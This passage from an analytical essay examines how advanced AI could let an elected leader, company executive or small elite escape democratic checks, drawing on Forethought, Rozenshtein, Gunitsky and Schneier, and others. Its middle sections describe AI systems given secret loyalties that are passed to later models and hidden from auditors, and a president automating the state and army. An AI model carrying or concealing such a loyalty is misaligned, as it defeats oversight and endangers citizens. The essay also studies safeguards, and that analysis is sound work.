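Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, gives grounds for disputing it. She argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from other AI. Software developers already need it to find security flaws before attackers do, and she expects auditors, police forces and eventually every country's military to need it too. A government that depends on AI in this way might find it hard to act against its supplier. When she wrote in June 2026, the top few companies were within months of one another, so a government could have turned to a competitor.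 The danger would be much greater after an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that one company leaves the others behind. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, builds a fictional scenario on this idea. In 2029, a company called Apex AI develops an AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists can.

The executives of such a company could be as powerful as any Caesar, but they would not be Caesarist rulers. Their power would come from owning something that others could not do without, so they would not need anyone's vote. The autocrat who overtakes the democracies does not need a mandate either, because he already rules, and any plebiscite he holds is for show.

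In the remaining scenario, the head of a democratic government allies with an AI company. He needs a mandate at least once, to get into office. If he then uses the company's AI to escape control by the legislature and the courts, he carries out a self-coup, as Louis-Napoleon did. This route fits Weber's account of Caesarism better than Gramsci's, since it requires an elected leader and a weak legislature but no deadlock between opposed forces. It is also close to what the outline on lodj.ma calls techno-Caesarism.

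AI companies are the ally in this route and the enemy in Botvinick's scenario, but the two are compatible. A candidate could win by attacking the companies and then need one of them to govern. Similarly, Louis-Napoleon broke the political power of the propertied classes but protected their wealth. A company facing a president who had promised to break it up would have a strong motive to offer him its services. The estimates don't count the role of popular anger separately, so they don't show how likely this sequence is. They do suggest that Botvinick is right to watch heads of government at least as closely as company executives.

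What the AI could do for the leader would determine whether the voters still mattered once the alliance was in place. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers AI systems with singular loyalty, which obey one person rather than the law or an institution.

### Gradual concentration without a Caesar

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, the Forethought researcher who wrote the 80,000 Hours scenario, also described a future with neither a coup nor a popular leader. In it, a small elite shapes the information people receive and their ideological commitments, until "a handful of people" in effect control the political decisions that matter. Elections continue but decide little. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed her, says the most important question may become whether elections matter at all, rather than who wins them.

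Hadshar's explanation is that checks and balances developed over centuries to restrain people who work at human speed and with human abilities. A legislature can hold hearings about a decision that took officials months, but it may not be able to follow a vast AI workforce that drafts, decides and acts within hours. The people who direct that workforce could get round the checks without formally abolishing any of them.

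This scenario meets one of the conditions for Caesarism, because the legislature loses its real power, but it lacks a direct popular mandate and a single ruler. "Oligarchy" describes it more accurately than "Caesarism without a Caesar", a phrase Gramsci used for coalition governments that came out of open political conflict. Hadshar's oligarchs do not arbitrate between opposed forces, and they would do best if nobody noticed a conflict.

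*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a scenario that does not require oligarchs either, because nobody needs to seek power. Companies and governments replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better, and those that refuse lose out to competitors that adopt it. Voting and consumer choice then lose their force. Economies and states have also had to serve human interests because they could not run without human participation, and this less visible protection weakens too. People in general would probably lose control, perhaps including those at the top.

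Gradual concentration of power also gives opponents no clear moment to resist, whereas people who objected to Louis-Napoleon's coup knew when to build barricades. But if elected bodies lose power over ten or twenty years, people may still notice that their votes change less than they used to, and blame the companies. Hadshar's oligarchy could therefore produce the anger that Botvinick fears, and a leader who promised to take power back from the oligarchs would be appealing to a real grievance.

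## Would a ruler with advanced AI still need followers?

A leader who won office on anger at the AI companies would still have to get his orders carried out. Every Caesar in the older literature relied on soldiers, officials and some public approval, and he could lose any of these.

In Forethought's April 2025 report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence. Soldiers hold the weapons, civil servants run the government and ordinary workers produce the wealth, so even a dictator shares power with many people. If machines did all this work and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need anyone's cooperation. The researchers mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and persuasion, and can also control robots. They thought it might plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

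Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei makes a similar point about existing dictatorships. People often refuse to be as inhumane as their rulers would like, and Amodei expects that AI would remove this limit.

### How AI could replace human supporters

A ruler could have AI systems that are openly loyal to him. The Forethought researchers don't expect this singular loyalty by default, since there will be pressure to build systems that follow the law. But a head of state often already commands the armed forces, so he can ask for machines that obey him without seeming to plot anything. It is also hard to specify what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. In a crisis, an army might deploy robots that follow both the law and the president, with no clear instruction about which comes first. The ruler would not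 need to control every unit, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve the government while working for someone else. An executive at a leading AI company is the most likely person to arrange this. Once AI does the company's research, he could order it to make the next generation of models loyal to him, and those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors. An army would test the systems it bought, but its testers might have weaker AI than the company did. In 2025 the researchers judged that developers could still train models to deceive only in basic ways that were easy to discover.

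The third risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people can use far more capable AI than everyone else. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, or a government could merge them into one national project. Within each developer, AI could replace the researchers who now work with the best models, leaving only a few executives or officials with access. They would have the equivalent of an enormous expert staff that their opponents lacked. They could also ask the AI how to get loyal systems adopted or hide their loyalty from auditors.

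A coup of this kind doesn't have to involve robot soldiers. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and the greater worry in recent decades has been backsliding, in which a head of state works within the political system to remove the checks on his power. Forethought gives several reasons to think that AI would make both more likely:

- Job losses and international tension could cause the kind of turmoil that raises the risk of coups.
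- A government that could live on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, a problem already familiar from countries rich in natural resources.
- Governments have legal powers that they rarely use for lack of staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them against his opponents.
- A leader with exclusive access would have better political and legal advice than anyone trying to stop him.

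In one of the report's illustrations, a head of state wins landslide elections with such advice, obtains emergency powers and then dissolves the legislature. Louis-Napoleon also rose through elections. Singular loyalty is the risk factor that best suits such a leader, because an elected president could demand it in public, while an executive with secretly loyal AI systems would never have to win votes.

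### An elected president who automates the state

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, explains how much of this an American president could do lawfully. Rozenshtein is a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division. Combining his argument with Forethought's scenarios gives a sequence that neither source sets out in full.

Suppose a candidate wins the presidency by promising to bring AI under the people's control. He needs votes to win, and he can keep citing them as a legal argument once in office. The unitary executive theory holds that the constitution gives the president control over everything the executive branch does. The Supreme Court has supported it partly on the ground that only the president and vice president are "elected by the entire Nation". Rozenshtein thinks this is a bad argument, but he follows it to its conclusion.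 If the president is the one official the whole nation chose, then the most democratically accountable government would be one where software applied his preferences to every decision. Rozenshtein doesn't use the word, but this claim is Caesarist because it sets a direct popular mandate against every institution that might slow the president down.

The president then has to control his officials. He nominally directs nearly three million employees in about 400 agencies, and he can't know what most of them are doing. They delay his orders, misread them or never find out what he wants. Rozenshtein thinks this constrains presidents more than the law does, and he describes an early use of AI to get round it. In 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency used Llama 2, Meta's freely available model, to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation.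 It later asked employees what they had done that week and used AI to judge whether their work was critical. Rozenshtein points out that the same technology could search every work message for signs of dissent, and that the law gives federal employees little protection against this.

A president could go further by training a model on his speeches, orders and posts to predict what he would want. Even a diligent president has time for only twenty or thirty major issues. The model could also supply his "opinion" on wetlands permits and organic labels, and he could occasionally check a sample of its decisions. At this stage, officials would still do the work and could still refuse. Voters would matter less. They could elect a Congress that banned the system, but the president could veto the ban, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. He would therefore no longer need a national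 majority, as long as slightly more than a third of one house supported him.

Next the ruler replaces his officials with AI. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch and orders it to put his directives first, with only minimal checks on whether they are legal. The press protests and officials resign, but he goes ahead and the courts let him. His popularity presumably helps, since judges and legislators are slower to confront a president the public likes. Mass resignations would cripple an ordinary government, but here they only speed up the replacement. Rozenshtein adds that Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore most minor offences. A president with enough AI could enforce every law to the letter, or only against his opponents.

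The president still has to deal with the end of his term. AI that obeys the office of president will obey whoever holds the office next, so an opponent who won the election would inherit it. Neither source discusses this, but it would make losing office much more dangerous for him. He could try to install a loyal successor, prevent the vote, or have the AI altered to obey him personally. Louis-Napoleon faced a similar problem in 1851. If the soldiers are still human, the president needs them to help him or at least stay in their barracks, and he is attempting an ordinary self-coup, which can fail. He can do without voters and followers only once autonomous weapons that obey him have replaced enough of the soldiers. According to the Forethought paper, he could then replace even the allies who had helped him.

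Years might separate these stages. Rozenshtein said in October 2025 that his argument required only current AI or that of the next few years, whereas an automated army requires much more advanced AI. In the meantime, a president could have a civil service that never refuses an order, while soldiers could still refuse. Whether officers obeyed would then matter even more than it did in 1851.

### Safeguards and their limits

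Forethought recommends rules for what AI may do, technical measures to enforce them, and a wider spread of power over AI. Developers would train models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone give a model a secret loyalty. Governments would ban partisan use of official AI, and no single person could command enough military AI to stage a coup. For instance, a large group of autonomous weapons might act only on orders that several officials had approved. Independent auditors would search models for secret loyalties, and security measures would apply even to a company's chief executive. Armies would buy AI from several developers, and legislators from all the main parties would learn what the most capable systems can do.

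A president who wanted absolute power would try to remove these safeguards, and the researchers concede that he might succeed. But they argue that a government can't change its contract with an AI company on its own, and that many people who would take an easy opportunity to seize power would not work to create one. The second argument is more convincing than the first, because a president who had won office by attacking the AI companies, as in Botvinick's scenario, could press them very hard to change their terms.

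Several of Rozenshtein's remedies depend on Congress. It could require its own approval before the executive deploys powerful AI, make emergency declarations lapse after 30 or 60 days, and hire enough experts to understand what the executive is doing. He acknowledges the obstacles, including the veto, official secrecy and both parties' liking for presidential power when they hold it. He also suggests that the slowness and independence of officials may protect against tyranny. Weber, by contrast, worried about officials whom no parliament controlled. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, agrees with Rozenshtein that officials who delay, leak and refuse have protected democracy, and warns that autocrats with AI surveillance will find and remove them unless democracies create new legal protections.

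### The people who run the machines

Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, doubts that automation can free a ruler from depending on people. The essay summarises an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier for *Foreign Affairs*. They begin with an old problem for autocrats, that the most capable subordinates are also the most dangerous. A general who wins wars is well placed to start a coup. Dictators therefore tend to appoint loyal mediocrities and govern badly as a result.

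AI might ease this trade-off by letting the ruler watch his subordinates more closely. China's Zero Trust system compared records in more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The technology seems to have worked, but the state still needed the people it exposed, and local governments began rolling the system back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

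The ruler could also replace his subordinates with AI. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could take over the work of about half the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of federal government operations within two years. But governments often announce more automation than they deliver.

Gunitsky and Schneier's main objection is that someone has to build, maintain and retrain the AI. A ruler can't judge this work himself, so he would depend on a few engineers instead of many officials. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman imperial guard that ended up selling the throne. The engineers could decide which warnings reach the ruler, or delay warnings during a revolt because they had made a deal with his rival.

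Their evidence comes from Russia, where IT specialists began to leave after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Kremlin offered those who stayed subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, exempted their firms from taxes, and later spared them from mobilisation. This shows an autocrat bargaining with people whose skills he needs. The case is weaker evidence about surveillance engineers, since the whole Russian economy needs programmers. Gunitsky answers that the regime can't know in advance which programmers it will need, so it has to keep them all.

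Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI and will have to rent it. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the giant data centre in Abu Dhabi that is central to the Emirates' plans. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler whose civil service ran on such models could lose that civil service overnight.

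More capable AI would weaken the argument about engineers. Gunitsky limits it to "the foreseeable future" and mentions a prominent AI researcher who thinks AI systems will soon run themselves. If they do, the ruler could dismiss the engineers but would have to trust systems he understands even less. Whoever trained those systems, or trained the systems that trained them, may have built in a secret loyalty. By this reasoning, which goes beyond what Gunitsky and Schneier argue, the ruler's dependence would shrink to the few people in charge when AI took over its own development. The argument about foreign suppliers should last longer, because a small country will not get its own frontier developer just because AI improves. It offers much less protection against a president of the United States, where several of the leading developers are.

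### The errors of automated repression

A ruler also has to find his opponents before they organise. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI can't do this reliably across a whole population. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for how suspicious someone must be before it flags them. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people, who become angry, and if it is high, real opponents escape notice. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

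Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99 per cent of the time. It will probably catch all ten or miss one. But it will also wrongly flag 1 per cent of the other 999,990, which is about 10,000 people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. The police can ignore the list, which makes the system useless, or spend their time alienating about 10,000 people.

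Anastasopoulos and Lian give two other reasons why the errors will persist. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, and local officials distort the data to look competent to their superiors. A study of Chinese censorship, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), found that the AI censored less accurately where there had been more repression, because frightened people reveal less in the data used to train it. Its accuracy fell further in crises, when people began to express their real views.

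The main case in Anastasopoulos and Lian is China's health code, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic. A red code could confine someone to their home, often with no explanation or workable appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anger at the controls grew into demonstrations in several cities that November, and the government announced a sweeping relaxation on 7 December. The case shows that automated control can provoke the unrest it is meant to prevent. It offers little evidence about prediction errors, however, because the lockdowns themselves caused much of the anger and the Henan incident was deliberate abuse.

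The article's claim that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic is too strong. If the system in the example were right 99.99 per cent of the time, it would flag about 100 innocent people, and AI investigators could cheaply check each case before anyone was arrested. Missing information would be harder for better AI to overcome. Some people decide to protest only when they see a crowd, so a scan the week before would not identify them, however good the model.

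A ruler whose AI finds every opponent still needs people to arrest them. Iran installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who defied the hijab law, but the cameras neither ended the defiance nor prevented a mass uprising in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian 2026) argues more generally that "seeing is not enforcing", because a regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. China also still relies on people for social control. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* describes the country's dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations.

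This is good evidence that today's autocrats need followers. They would stop needing them if robots could do the work of the militias and the police, as the Forethought researchers assume robots eventually will. The calibration dilemma would also matter much less. False accusations are dangerous for a ruler because angry people can strike, riot or win over the soldiers he sends against them. If he needed neither workers nor soldiers, he would be hard to remove even though he was badly informed and misjudged a great many people.

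### What this does to the older theories

None of these writers on AI applies the argument to Marx or Gramsci, but a ruler who needed no followers would fit neither account well. Marx's Bonaparte stood above the classes but still needed their votes, money and labour. A ruler with automated production, administration and force would not have to serve or balance any class. Full automation would put everyone else in the position of Marx's Roman proletariat, unable to stop production because they took no part in it.

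Gramsci's theory has a similar difficulty, because the ruler would have no deadlock to exploit if no group in society could do serious harm to another or to the ruler. The theory could still explain how the ruler came to power, since that would have happened while people's votes, labour and obedience still counted.

If automation were less complete, some of the balance would remain. A president who depended on two AI companies, a foreign chip supplier and a partly human army would have to play them off against one another, and Gramsci's questions about who allies with whom would still be useful. But these groups would be much smaller than the classes Gramsci had in mind, and most citizens would belong to none of them.

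Such a president might still want plebiscites. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by making resistance look hopeless, and a huge "yes" vote can have the same effect on officers or suppliers who are thinking of changing sides. Once nobody could resist him, he could still hold votes out of vanity or habit, but he would not need to win them.
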